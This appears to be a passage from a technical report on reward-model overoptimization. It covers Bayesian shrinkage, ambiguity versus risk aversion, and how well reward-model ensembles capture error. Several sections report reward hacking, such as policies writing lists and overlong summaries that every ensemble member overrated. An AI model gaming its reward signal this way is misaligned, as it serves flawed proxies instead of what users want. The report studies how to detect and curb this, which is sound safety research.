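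The scores can help determine the prior. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. The first has an exact label, 50. Each of the other labels equals the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those nine labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so a naive chooser takes the box marked 60. But the nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so only about 7% of the variance seems to come from differences in the number of coins. Shrinking the 60 accordingly toward the nine labels' average of 48.6 gives about 49.4, which makes the exact 50 the better choice, and it was, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other nine boxes.

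### The KL penalty as Bayesian updating

The Bayesian explanation of the KL penalty also fits this view. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the reference policy π_ref by exp(r/β), has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the best policy is the posterior. Training moves the policy toward that posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) relies on this result and gives a short proof.

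On this reading, β sets how much evidence a point of reward provides. Response B's one-point lead over A in the earlier example multiplies B's odds by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, as if the one score were ten independent pieces of evidence. An overoptimized policy is then the result of giving a noisy signal too much weight.

Korbak and colleagues, though, defend the KL penalty mainly because a language model should produce varied text. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, which they consider a defect even when the reward is perfect. Their reasoning would therefore justify a KL penalty even if the developers were certain about what people want.

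It also doesn't correct overestimates. The prior covers which response to give, not how good each response is, and the update uses every score without adjustment. If the familiar and novel responses above are equally likely under the reference policy, training with β = 1 gives the novel one 73% of their combined probability, although its expected true reward is lower. Training on the shrunken scores would reduce that to 20%. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they took the reward model as given, and that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings. Averaging exp(r/β) over the possible rewards wouldn't help either, because that calculation raised uncertain rewards in *A Unifying Lens*.

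*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an earlier finding that fits this assessment. At the same KL distance from the reference policy, training with an explicit penalty produced more proxy reward than training without one, but no more true reward.

### Does uncertainty about probabilities reduce to probability?

An agent needs probabilities for the true reward to shrink a score, and advocates of ambiguity aversion doubt that it always has them. Bayesians answer that an agent can average over uncertainty about a probability as it does over any other uncertainty. Suppose response C helps a user with probability 0.5, and response D helps with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely. D's overall chance of helping is also 0.5, so for a single user the two responses are equally good.

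This reduction still lets a Bayesian distinguish C from D. If two users receive the same response, the probability that it helps both is 0.25 for C and 0.34 for D. Trying D once, unlike trying C, also gives evidence about how well it will work next time. Both differences come from the probabilities, so the Bayesian needs no separate dislike of unknown odds.

The case for maxmin begins with people who can't narrow a probability to a single number. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance that users prefer formal answers is between 0.4 and 0.6. One action subtracts 9 points and adds 20 if users prefer formal answers. Another subtracts 9 and adds 20 if they don't. At worst, each action loses 1 point on average, so a maxmin agent rejects either one alone. It accepts the two together, which earn 2 points for certain. No single probability can produce this pattern, because the two actions' expected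 gains add up to 2, so at least one must be positive. Yet the agent's reasoning isn't obviously foolish, since it takes a guaranteed gain and declines gambles that may lose points on average.

A defender of expected utility can reply that an agent has to act on some estimate. Declining is also an action, and whether it is wise depends on the same odds. Much of maxmin's appeal may also come from ordinary suspicion. People who offer bets often know something that the bettor doesn't, so a Bayesian also turns down many bets. The top result of a search for high scores deserves similar suspicion, and analysis of the optimizer's curse quantifies the expected overestimate.

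Maxmin can also lead to reckless choices. Suppose that under both of two plausible reward models, response E gains 300 points with probability 1% and loses 1 point otherwise, for an average of 2.01. Response F earns a sure 2 under the first model and a sure 10 under the second. Maxmin picks E because its worst-case average of 2.01 exceeds F's 2, even though E loses a point 99% of the time. The rule guards against uncertainty about which model is right, but not against risk within each model.

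At other times the rule makes an agent extremely cautious. If the plausible set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that a response will help, a maxmin agent won't risk losing one point for a chance to gain a billion. It acts as though an opponent picked the reward function after seeing its choice. A Bayesian who believed in such an opponent would act the same way, but she would drop the belief after enough good luck. The worst case is built into a maxmin agent's decision rule, so only evidence that shrinks the plausible set can make the agent less cautious.

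These are good objections to pure maxmin over a badly chosen set, but they are weaker against Ellsberg's mixture of best estimate and worst case. If the best estimate gives the two models equal weight, that rule picks F once the agent's confidence ρ exceeds 0.0025. Concave utility would also steer an agent away from E, and a maxmin agent can have concave utility too. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* holds that people sometimes can't assign probabilities, perhaps including for AI, but that choosing by the worst case still has serious problems.

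### Armstrong's reply to Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimize for it. Many proposed remedies abandon expected utility. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that developers should first check whether they have told the agent everything they know, including what they are unsure about.

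In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong imagines 1,005 features of the world that people might care about. The agent knows five that matter, and it knows that 100 of the other 1,000 also matter, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a feature raises that feature from 0 to √x. If its utility function contains only the five known features, it fails in the usual Goodhart way, spending 200 on each to raise them to about 14 and leaving everything else at zero.

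Now let utility be the average of all 105 features that matter. Each unknown feature has a one-in-ten chance of being among them, so it counts a tenth as much as a known one. If all features cost the same, the agent raises the five known ones to about 8.2 and the unknown ones to about 0.8. Armstrong then supposes that human values are fragile, so an outcome is only as good as the lowest of the 105 features. In that case the agent raises all 1,005 features to about 1. Even if 40 of the unknown features cost 40 times as much as the rest, it raises every feature to about 0.62, because there is a 99% chance that at least one of those 40 matters.

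This agent is very cautious, yet it maximizes expected utility throughout. The minimum in the last version describes what people want, not how the agent treats unknown odds. Armstrong concedes that someone still has to list the 1,000 candidates and the example assumes people never want less of a feature.

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) argues more generally that anyone who prefers a worst-case rule needs a reason to expect it to work better. Developers can then build that reason into the prior or the utility functions, where the agent can weigh it against other goals. An agent that follows a plain worst-case rule can't make such trade-offs. Even if only one of a trillion trillion candidate features matters, it won't let any of them turn negative, whatever it would gain.

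Armstrong admits that the argument isn't fully proven, and it looks weakest on theorems about worst-case rules. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers every reward function in their confidence set but doesn't show which are likelier, so it doesn't determine a Bayesian's prior. A comment on the post raises another hard case, in which an opponent has hidden landmines along a vehicle's possible routes and the driver has to find the opponent's best strategy, which is a worst-case calculation. A Bayesian can make that calculation too, but only because she has good reason to believe the opponent exists.

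### When the prior or the hypotheses are wrong

Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from. In the example with the familiar and novel responses, the agent's choice depends heavily on those distributions. If the developers believe that the novel response's error variance is 0.25 when it is 3, they correct its score to 3.2 and the agent picks it, though its expected true reward is 1. An error in the prior can also make the agent pick the novel response. If the developers think true reward has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the corrected values are 2.9 for the familiar response and 3 for the novel one.

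Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The developers set the lowest reward they would accept, and the agent picks the response that can tolerate the largest error in its score before falling below that minimum, with error measured in units specific to each response. If those units are standard deviations and the minimum is 2, the familiar response tolerates an error of 2 standard deviations and the novel one only about 1.2. The method still depends on knowing how much noisier the novel score is.

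*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong, questions realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Bayesian guarantees usually depend on it. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on worst cases, tries to do without it.) If every candidate reward function is somewhat wrong, their average is somewhat wrong too, and a strong optimizer can exploit it as well. Even including the true function may not be enough. Suppose the true function has a weight of 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each. A response worth −10 under the true function and 8 under each of the others has an expected reward of 0.8, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing.

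In a comment on that post, Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary and plans to ensure it by defining human preferences as the output of a specified process. Armstrong adds that the true function is much safer when it includes steep losses. If the bad response were worth −100 under that function, the expected reward would be −35.2 and the agent would avoid it. That is right, but the developers must already know that such losses are possible. The *AISC team report*, on a 2023 research project, similarly says that maximizing expected utility would be optimal with an ideal distribution over goals, but that specifying and updating that distribution is intractable in practice.

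A worst-case agent has this problem too, since it has no guarantee if its plausible set omits the true reward function. But it only has to decide whether to include a function, whereas a Bayesian must also decide how much weight to give it.

The last reply is that no single prior can produce the Ellsberg pattern. The optimizer's curse can't explain it either, because the bettor hasn't searched for an overrated urn. But neither point shows that a safeguard needs ambiguity aversion, because developers want to avoid overrated responses, not to imitate Ellsberg's bettors.

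### When the error variance is unknown

For the novel responses that cause the most trouble, developers rarely know the error variance. A Bayesian can treat it as one more unknown. Suppose it is either 0.25 or 9 for novel responses, with equal probability, and true reward again has mean 0 and variance 1. A response's score is then also evidence about how noisy the score is:

| Score | Probability that the variance is 9 | Expected true reward |
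|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

A response that scores 4 has a lower expected value than one that scores 2, because the higher score is much more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent response. So the reduction claim still holds when the variance is unknown, and averaging over the possible variances makes the agent more cautious than many explicit penalties would.

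But the objection about the prior is strongest here. Suppose the developers think large errors are rare among novel responses and put the chance of the higher variance at 1%. A novel response that scores 4 then has an expected true reward of 1.8, and the agent prefers the familiar response at 2.4. If they put the chance at 0.1%, the expected reward rises to 3.0 and the agent prefers the novel response. People would have to check hundreds or thousands of such responses to tell 1% from 0.1%, and nobody has compared these responses. The objection about missing hypotheses also applies, because the calculation assumes errors centered on zero under either variance. In the original example, with a known variance of 3, a novel response scoring 4 had an expected true reward of 1. If the reward model overrates such responses by 2 points on average, that falls to 0.5.

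The Ellsberg objection is relevant only when the developers can't choose between 1% and 0.1%. An agent that gives the two figures equal weight values the novel response at 2.2, and a maxmin agent that keeps both figures values it at 1.8. Both agents pick the familiar response, which is worth 2.4. If the familiar response were worth 2 instead, the first agent would pick the novel response and the second would not, and nobody could tell from the recorded comparisons which was right.

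## Can behavior tell ambiguity aversion from risk aversion?

A cautious agent's choices may not reveal why it is cautious. In the earlier example about formal answers, a maxmin agent rejects each of two actions that gain 11 points or lose 9, depending on what users prefer, but accepts the pair, which gains 2 for certain. An agent that values every point equally would not make these choices with any single probability for what users prefer, but a risk-averse agent could. If it thinks both preferences equally likely and has the utility function −exp(−r/10), either action alone is as bad as losing 3.3 points for certain, so it also rejects each one and accepts the pair.

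An observer therefore needs choices where the two attitudes lead to different behavior. Bets on a single kind of uncertainty include no such choices under one well-known worst-case rule.

### Multiplier preferences

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed multiplier preferences in 2001. As before, an imagined adversary may change the probabilities but pays θ times the KL divergence from the best guess. An act f is then worth

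V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ · KL(p ‖ q) }.

Here q is the best guess, p is the adversary's distribution, and u is a utility function.

The minimum has the same solution as the entropic measure, with utilities in place of rewards:

V(f) = −θ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/θ)].

The right-hand side no longer contains an adversary. It ranks acts by E_q[φ(u(f))], where φ(z) = −exp(−z/θ). This is ordinary expected utility under the best guess q, with the extra exponential function φ applied to u.

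Suppose two equally trusted reward models score a response at 1 and 0, and θ = 1. An agent that imagines an adversary values the response at 0.380, as before. An agent that imagines no adversary but has the utility function −exp(−r) averages the utilities −0.368 and −1 to get −0.684, which is the utility of a certain score of 0.380. The two agents assign the same value to this response and to every other bet on which reward model is right.

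Economists still describe the same formula both ways. In *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026) study households that apply it to their future utility. They call these households risk-sensitive and note that their preferences are equivalent to multiplier preferences with θ equal to one divided by the degree of risk sensitivity.

### Strzalecki's theorem

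Strzalecki (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that this overlap is unique within two broad families of preferences, variational preferences and second-order expected utility. Variational preferences are worst-case rules in which the adversary's penalty for choosing a distribution p can be any suitable function c(p), not just a multiple of the KL divergence. If the penalty is zero inside a plausible set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin expected utility. Second-order expected utility has no adversary. It computes the expected utility of an act in each state, applies a curve φ, and averages the results under a single distribution q.

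By the theorem, the preferences in both families are exactly the multiplier preferences, with ordinary expected utility as the case where θ is infinite. A model with an adversary and a model with a curve φ can therefore produce the same choices only if the adversary's penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence and φ is a straight line or a negative exponential. Strzalecki also showed that, among variational preferences, only multiplier preferences satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, provided at least three separate events matter to the person.

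The proof depends on how the agent's choices respond when every outcome improves by the same amount. Adding k to each act's utility in every state raises its worst-case value by k, because the adversary can't change a constant, so the ranking of acts stays the same. With a square-root curve, the ranking can change. An even chance of 9 or 0 is worth a sure 2.25, so the agent prefers a sure 3. If we add 16 to everything, an even chance of 25 or 16 is worth 20.25, and the agent now prefers it to a sure 19. Among increasing concave curves, only straight lines and negative exponentials never reverse a choice in this way.

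This matters for reward models because their scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of them shouldn't change which response a system prefers. A developer who wants a risk-averse curve over scores therefore has reason to choose the exponential, the one curve that an observer could also interpret as caution about an adversary.

Other worst-case rules are easier to tell from risk aversion. A maxmin bettor makes the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-color urn. Those choices violate the sure-thing principle, so no utility function over payoffs can explain them. A bettor with multiplier preferences who treated all three colors as equally likely and as one source of uncertainty would be indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

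The worst-member rule can also violate the sure-thing principle, but only when there are ties. With five equally weighted models and θ = 0.01, the entropic measure is never more than 0.016 above the lowest score. If every choice on record was between responses whose lowest scores differ by more than that, an extremely risk-averse agent would have made all the same choices. A smaller θ lowers this bound, so any finite record without ties is consistent with both ambiguity aversion and extreme risk aversion.

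### When a robust plan is also a risk-averse one

The same ambiguity arises for conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the earlier example, where eight ensemble members scored a response at 1 and two at −1, the worst half averaged 0.2. An adversary who can at most double the probability of any member produces the same number. The adversary raises the total probability of the two low scores from 20% to 40%, so the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

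CVaR is a coherent risk measure. For rewards, this means that improving the outcome in every state never lowers the value, a sure bonus adds exactly its own amount, doubling all rewards doubles the value, and two gambles combined are worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values. Under mild conditions, every coherent risk measure equals the lowest expected reward over some set of distributions. An agent can use such a measure without doubting the odds. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair can still value a bet on it by the average of its worst half of outcomes, and the matching set then includes heavily biased coins even though she is sure that this coin isn't biased.

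*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends this link to decisions over many steps. A controller minimizes expected cost against the worst distribution in the plausible set for random disturbances, such as changes in the weather. Under certain conditions, this robust MDP has the same solution as minimizing a coherent risk measure of the total cost. The state must be a single number, and future costs must rise with it. The plausible set must be law invariant, meaning that if it allows a certain reweighting of equally likely events, it also allows every reshuffling of those weights among the events. The set must also contain a most extreme reweighting.

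If the next state also rises with the disturbance, the worst distribution at each step doesn't depend on what the controller does. The robust problem then reduces to minimizing expected cost under that fixed distribution. The same policy could therefore come from a controller that is averse to ambiguity, averse to risk, or neutral to both but expecting bad conditions.

One of Bäuerle and Glauner's applications shows how this can happen. The owner of a wind turbine announces how much energy she will supply, stores any surplus in a battery, and pays a penalty for any shortfall that the battery can't cover. She doesn't know the distribution of the wind. If one distribution in her plausible set makes low wind more likely than the others do, whatever the threshold for "low", then that distribution is the worst case for every announcement she might make, and her announcements match those of someone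 who believes the site has little wind.

We can look for a difference using the law-invariance condition, which implies that an act's value depends only on how likely each payoff is under the best guess. An agent that meets this condition and considers both colors equally likely in Urn I must therefore value bets on Urn I and Urn II equally, whereas Ellsberg's typical bettor values them differently.

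### A second source of uncertainty

Strzalecki concludes that observers can't distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility unless they see bets on more than one source, such as an urn with unknown contents (Urn I) and an urn with known contents (Urn II). Let the reward r be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let θ be 1. A bettor with multiplier preferences and no other curvature values a bet on Urn I at 0.38 and a bet on Urn II at 0.5, because her adversary can change only the unknown odds. A bettor who maximizes the expected value of −exp(−r) values both bets at 0.38. The two bettors would always agree about Urn I, so an observer has to ask about Urn II as well to tell them apart.

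The size of the gap between the urns also measures θ. *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) used surveys of more than 5,000 Dutch and American adults. Each person could win 15 euros or dollars by betting on an urn of 100 yellow and purple balls in unknown proportion. The surveys varied the contents of a second, known urn until the person found both bets equally good. The median Dutch respondent was indifferent when the known chance of winning was 40.6%, and the median American when it was 47.0%. If winning counts as 15, these correspond to a θ of about 20 and 50. About 23% of the Dutch and 36% of the Americans preferred the unknown odds, so Baillon and colleagues extended the model to allow an imagined helper in place of the adversary.

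They also point out that a single parameter can't separate how much a person dislikes ambiguity from how much of it she perceives. An observer may not know the agent's best guess either. Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, shows that even fully knowing the worst-case probabilities an agent uses doesn't determine both its best guess and its preferences. Suppose an agent has two reward models and acts as if the one giving the lower score has a 73% chance of being right. It could consider the models equally likely and have θ = 1, or it could have no ambiguity aversion and a corrected estimate of 73%. To tell these cases apart, an observer can swap the two models' scores and check whether the extra weight moves to the other model.

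Richer data can separate the two attitudes person by person, but imperfectly. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyzed how 154 people divided money among three assets at many different prices. Each asset paid off in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportion. People could avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds. A model that weights the worst and best cases explained 42.9% of the subjects better, and a model with a single prior of 1/3 for each state explained 44.8% of them better. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth models that resemble second-order expected utility, because the choices determine only the product of the ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility.

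*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave several small open-weight language models Ellsberg's choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most of them chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. Steering two of them toward sadness made them less averse to the unknown urn. These gambles were described in a prompt, so the results don't show how a policy trained on a reward model treats uncertain scores.

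### A two-source test for reward models

This report proposes a test that replaces the two urns with two responses. One user will receive a response and rate it either 0 or 2. The developers have an ensemble of reward models, and each model predicts how a large group of judges representing the users would rate each response.

Every reward model predicts that half the judges would give response A a 0 and half would give it a 2. Half the models predict that every judge would give response B a 0, and the other half predict that every judge would give it a 2. If the models have equal weight, each response has an even chance of earning 0 or 2 from the user. A Bayesian who accepts these weights is indifferent between A and B, however risk-averse she is.

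The first three rules in the table use each model's average predicted rating. For A, that average is 1 in every model. For B, it is 0 in half the models and 2 in the rest, which gives a population variance of 1. The variance-penalty rule subtracts half the variance. The last two rules use the full predicted distributions.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-member rule | 1 | 0 |
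| Variance-penalty rule | 1 | 0.5 |
| 25% quantile of all predicted ratings, pooled | 0 | 0 |
| Average of each model's own 25% quantile | 0 | 1 |

The mean penalizes neither response, so it is neutral to both kinds of uncertainty. The two ensemble rules penalize only B. Aversion to spread in the user's rating can't explain that penalty, because the spread is the same for both responses. The ensemble rules' choices match those of Ellsberg's typical bettor, who accepts known odds but avoids unknown ones.

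The pooled quantile penalizes both responses equally, as a risk-averse agent would if it treated all uncertainty alike. Rigter and colleagues' method, which samples from all its models before applying a risk measure, has the same property. The last rule penalizes only A, so it is averse to disagreement among judges but not among models. Dorka's quantile reward model is closest to this rule, because it predicts the spread of ratings and leaves out uncertainty about the model itself.

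The result depends on the formula's inputs as much as on the formula itself. With θ = 1, the entropic measure values both responses at 0.57 if it uses the pooled ratings, but values A at 1 and B at 0.57 if it uses the models' averages. Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models give one number per response, so an ensemble of them can't penalize A for disagreement among judges.

A system might penalize only B because it trusts the lower-scoring models more, not because it is averse to ambiguity. To check this, we can swap the predictions of the ensemble's two halves, so that the models that predicted 0 now predict 2 and vice versa. A system that trusts one half more will rank B below A in one version and above A in the other. If it prefers A in both versions, no fixed weights can explain its choices, for the same reason that no single prior explains a preference for Urn II on both colors.

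The system might instead be correcting an overestimate. Suppose it expects average ratings to be around 0 with a variance of 1, and treats the variance across models as error. Shrinkage toward 0 then gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.5, the same values as the variance-penalty rule. The two rules disagree if every rating is lowered by 2, so that both responses have a mean of −1. The variance-penalty rule gives A −1 and B −1.5, so it still prefers A. Shrinkage leaves A at −1 but raises B to −0.5, so it prefers B.

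A harder problem is that real systems serve many users. If 1,000 people receive response A, their average rating will almost certainly be close to 1. If they receive B, the average will be either 0 or 2. A developer who trusts the probabilities but dislikes spread in the average rating will prefer A out of ordinary risk aversion. The test rules out this explanation only if the stake is a single user's rating. When one policy answers everyone, someone with no aversion to ambiguity can sensibly penalize disagreement among reward models but not among judges.

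No known study runs this test, but several measure the two kinds of uncertainty it needs. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) has each reward model predict a distribution of human preferences, and uses disagreement across an ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) detects both kinds and applies an uncertainty penalty to the reward, which reduced reward hacking. A penalty that responds to both kinds of uncertainty should lower A as well as B.

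*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* is the closest related work. It gives separate weights to disagreement among learned value estimates and to variation among annotators, so setting either weight to zero would produce a system that penalizes only one of the two responses. However, the annotators are simulated. The method also assumes that reward errors tend to be larger where either kind of uncertainty is larger, so its argument for a penalty is based on expected error rather than a dislike of unknown odds.

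Running the test on real reward models would also require removing differences in their zero points. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions. The median variance of their scores for the preferred response ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. Some of that variance may only reflect different zero points, so the paper also measured the variance of the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses. This difference still varied across models, though much less on reasoning prompts.

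### Agents trained for one attitude at a time

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to be sensitive to risk or to ambiguity, with a different method for each, rather than inferring an attitude from behavior. They started from meta-learning, which trains an agent with memory on many related tasks. The standard version leads to an agent that maximizes expected reward given what it has observed, and is neutral to both risk and ambiguity.

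Training made the agents sensitive to risk by making their luck depend on their expectations. The environment drew several possible next states and tended to pick those that the agent valued highly or, to make an agent risk-averse, those that it valued least. An agent that keeps having bad luck learns to value a gamble at roughly its mean minus a multiple of its variance, and the multiple grows as the luck gets worse.

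To respond to ambiguity, an agent needed a way to detect unfamiliar situations, so Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 agents on urns of white, green and red marbles, worth 0, 1 and −1. The agents' value estimates were similar for these urns but diverged when an urn contained a new color. A top-level policy then learned to act on the mean and standard deviation of these estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the ensemble had never encountered, and the researchers set their reward to −1, 0, 1 or 2.

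In the tests, agents chose between an urn full of white marbles and a mixed one. Some agents received a full description of both urns and chose once, while others learned the contents over 20 draws. For each condition, the researchers trained five agents and tested them on all 66 possible mixtures. Agents trained with bad luck usually chose the white urn, and agents trained with good luck preferred the mixed urn, especially when its rewards varied a lot.

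The ambiguity tests used yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the top-level policy. The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles. As that number increased, the top-level policy chose the white urn more often if blue marbles had lost it a point in training, and the mixed urn more often if they had earned it reward. The same thing happened in a grid world with 20 scattered marbles, some of them a new color, gray. Agents with bad experiences of novelty picked up fewer gray marbles, and missed some of the valuable green ones while avoiding other marbles.

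The experiments show that developers can train either attitude separately, at least in small tasks, but not that an observer could tell the two apart afterward. In every urn test the alternative was a sure 0, so the mixed urn differed from it in both risk and ambiguity. Grau-Moya and colleagues compare the attitudes in a thought experiment with four pairs of boxes. A risk-averse agent with a uniform prior and a risk-neutral, ambiguity-averse agent choose differently in only one pair, where a known gamble with a mean of 0 competes with a sure 0. An agent averse to both risk and ambiguity would match the risk-averse agent in all four. To tell those two agents apart, an observer would need to see them choose between a known and an unknown gamble with equal spread, like the choice between responses A and B.

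The training method also makes it hard to say which explanation fits the ambiguity-averse agents. The top-level policy maximized expected reward throughout training, and it learned to avoid novelty because disagreement in the ensemble had coincided with losses. An agent with a corrected estimate would avoid a new color of marble for the same reason. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the attitude as a property of the data, not a fixed trait of the agent. By that account, a policy could learn to avoid responses on which reward models disagree simply because such responses have usually been bad.

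## Do ensembles of reward models contain the real error?

Avoiding responses on which reward models disagree makes sense only if disagreement usually accompanies error. Penalties on spread, such as the worst-member rule and the variance-penalty rule, all depend on this assumption. They don't help with a response that every member overrates equally, so their value depends on how often that happens.

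### Early success with a simulated true reward

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of these rules in language-model training, and its results were encouraging. In place of human judgment, it used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label which response was better in pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of these preferences to simulate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data.

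One test used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, ensembles reached a higher gold reward than single reward models. The paper's abstract reports a largest gain of 70%, while its detailed results show about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble mean eventually led to overoptimization, but the worst-member and variance-penalty rules avoided it.

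In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, β = 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance across ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the ensemble mean, but only about 20% under the variance-penalty rule. So policies drift toward responses on which reward models disagree, and penalizing disagreement can largely prevent this. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but there was little further gain from a fifth.

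Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which favored ensembles because the noise contained no consistent mistake for all five members to learn. Human preferences do contain consistent patterns, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, and a policy can take these much too far.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and a more varied set of reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned five reward models from each copy, giving 25 for each task and model size.

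On new comparisons similar to the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run overrated many of the same responses, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, like Coste and colleagues', understates the uncertainty.

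Varying the pretraining helped. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the original model's summary 90% of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. The figure was 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single reward model. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked about as well as any other rule. Using the lowest member's score was generally worse.

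Eisenstein and colleagues examined the policies' outputs after reinforcement learning and found five habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the preference data were lists, but the policy trained on the ensemble wrote lists roughly half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and shared twice as much text with the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes.

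Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty fairly well for responses near the line between good and bad in the training data, but underestimate it for responses far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and the policy learned to write summaries much longer than the ones people had compared.

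Some shared errors may also come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, differ systematically in their values. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. The members of an ensemble built on a single base model would share that model's biases, even if each were fine-tuned with a different seed.

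### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses these errors. In a simple version of their analysis, reward model j gives a response the score

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the true reward, c is the error that all members share, and u_j is the member's own error. (They also allow a constant offset for each prompt, which doesn't affect which response wins.) Suppose that the errors average zero across responses, that they are independent of each other, and that every u_j has the same variance. Then for an ensemble of J members,

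variance of the error in the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

Disagreement here is the variance of a response's scores across the ensemble's members. It depends only on the errors that differ between members, which averaging already reduces. The error that all members share doesn't affect disagreement, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

In an ensemble of five with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the average disagreement is 0.8 and the error in the mean has a variance of 0.2. In another ensemble of five, with Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.1, the average disagreement is only 0.08, but the error in the mean has a variance of 0.92. A developer who judged the ensembles by how well their members agree would trust the second, even though its mean is less accurate.

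The worst-member rule, the variance-penalty rule and the risk measures described earlier don't remove the shared error either. If the error adds 1 to every member's score, it also adds 1 to the result of each rule, however strong the penalty.

### Why scores alone can't reveal the shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot estimate the shared error from the scores without further assumptions. For any function h that averages zero across the responses to a prompt, adding h to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves every score the same, because the two changes cancel. The same scores are therefore compatible with different true rewards and different shared errors.

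Suppose a language model is equally likely to write response A or response B, and every reward model in an ensemble scores A at 6 and B at 4. Those may be the true rewards. But B may be much better than A, with true rewards of 3 for A and 7 for B, so that every reward model overrates A by 3 points and underrates B by 3. The reward models agree with each other in both cases, and adding more with the same flaw would not change the scores.

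Given the proof, the developer has to either assume something about the structure of the errors or get outside information about the true reward, for example by asking people or checking answers with a program.

### What a search does with the remaining error

The more strongly the members' errors are correlated, the less an ensemble helps. If each member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the error in the mean has variance σ²/J_eff, where

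J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The effective size of an ensemble is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate. Five members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 have an effective size of 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Twenty such members have an effective size of about 1.6, and adding more cannot raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

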